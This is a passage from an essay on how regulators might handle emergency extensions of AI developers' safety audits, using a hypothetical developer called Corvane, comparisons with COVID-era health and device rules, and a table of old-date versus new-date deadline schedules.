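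Requiring fresh findings for each extension doesn't guarantee that the extensions will end. The US health secretary had to renew the COVID-19 public health emergency every 90 days, and it still lasted more than three years, until May 2023. An extension therefore also needs a final date. For yearly audits, 13 August in this example seems late enough, and six-monthly reports should have about half as long.

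The objection to a final date is that a war may outlast it. If that happens, the regulator could still waive the fine but list the audit as overdue. Corvane could keep running its existing models with extra monitoring, but couldn't release a more capable one until the audit was done. The regulator is more likely to enforce this than a full shutdown because it is milder.

### What should continue in the meantime?

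An emergency should never delay incident reports. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines matter more than usual when no outside auditors are visiting, and automated checks of filters and model versions should keep running for the same reason.

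The developer could also provide a short interim self-assessment, signed by a senior executive. At Corvane, it would list the models and safeguards that had changed since the last audit, any incidents, and any audit findings that remained open. It would be weak evidence, because Corvane would be judging itself, and would add work during a crisis. But the list should be short if little has changed, and if Corvane can't produce it, the regulator should know that. Under the Illinois law, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can also lead to a penalty, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

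Whether the developer may release new models during an extension is a harder question. The EU's device rules would suggest a freeze on significant changes. In 2020, however, one US accreditor of surgery centres postponed renewals but continued first-time surveys to add healthcare capacity, according to Becker's ASC Review's *AAAASF, Joint Commission suspend routine surveys indefinitely*. Putting first-time reviews ahead of renewals makes some sense for AI too, because auditors know less about a new model than about an old one. A complete freeze could stop Corvane from repairing a dangerous fault, so it should remain free to fix security holes and strengthen filters. A much more capable model should wait or get its own outside check first.

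The extension should be public. When the EU extended its device certificates, many documents still showed the old expiry date, and manufacturers had to give customers a separate declaration or a letter from the notified body. A public register would be simpler. An entry might read "extended to 15 May 2030; last full audit covers 2028", so that nobody mistakes an extended status for a recent pass. A company recovering from a disaster could complain that publishing the extension is unfair or would attract hackers. The register could omit details of the cause until it was safe to publish them.

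### Old date or new date?

IAF and UKAS keep the original schedule after a late audit, while CMS counted the next interval for nursing homes from the late one. The choice makes a large difference over several years. Suppose a developer published its last yearly report on 31 March 2029 and gets a six-month extension for the next one. Six months is longer than a yearly audit should need, but it is the usual limit in other fields.

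| Report | Original deadline | One extension, old date | One extension, new date | Extension every time, old date | Extension every time, new date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 March 2030 | 30 September 2030 | 30 September 2030 | 30 September 2030 | 30 September 2030 |
| Second | 31 March 2031 | 31 March 2031 | 30 September 2031 | 30 September 2031 | 31 March 2032 |
| Third | 31 March 2032 | 31 March 2032 | 30 September 2032 | 30 September 2032 | 30 September 2033 |

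With one extension, the delayed report comes 18 months after the previous one, whether the regulator counts the next deadline from the old date or the new one. If it counts from the old date, the next report follows only six months later and the schedule is back to normal. If it counts from the new date, every later report is six months behind the original schedule.

Repeated extensions widen the difference. The third report is six months late under the old-date rule but 18 months late under the new-date rule, where each extension adds to the last. The yearly audit then happens every 18 months, and a developer would gain a lasting benefit from every emergency it could persuade a regulator to recognise.

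Neither rule makes up for the first delay. If the March 2029 report covered calendar year 2028, its oldest evidence would be 27 months old at the original deadline and 33 months old when the late report replaced it. The late audit should also cover the months of the extension, or nobody may ever examine how the developer behaved during the emergency.

The best argument for the new date is that auditors may not be able to do two audits so close together. CMS would have faced thousands of extra surveys if it had made states catch up. If the yearly audits of six AI developers were postponed by six months and the next audits kept their original dates, the auditors would have to do 12 audits in a year. By the earlier estimate, that would take 24 full-time specialists instead of 12. The developers' own experts would also have to explain the same safeguards twice in six months.

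A regulator can solve most of this by keeping the original date for the second audit and making that audit smaller. The auditor could reuse recent work and examine only new models, changed safeguards and any problems the late audit found. If the emergency affected the whole industry, the regulator could stagger the smaller audits over a few months, as long as it published each new date and returned every developer to its original schedule by the third report.
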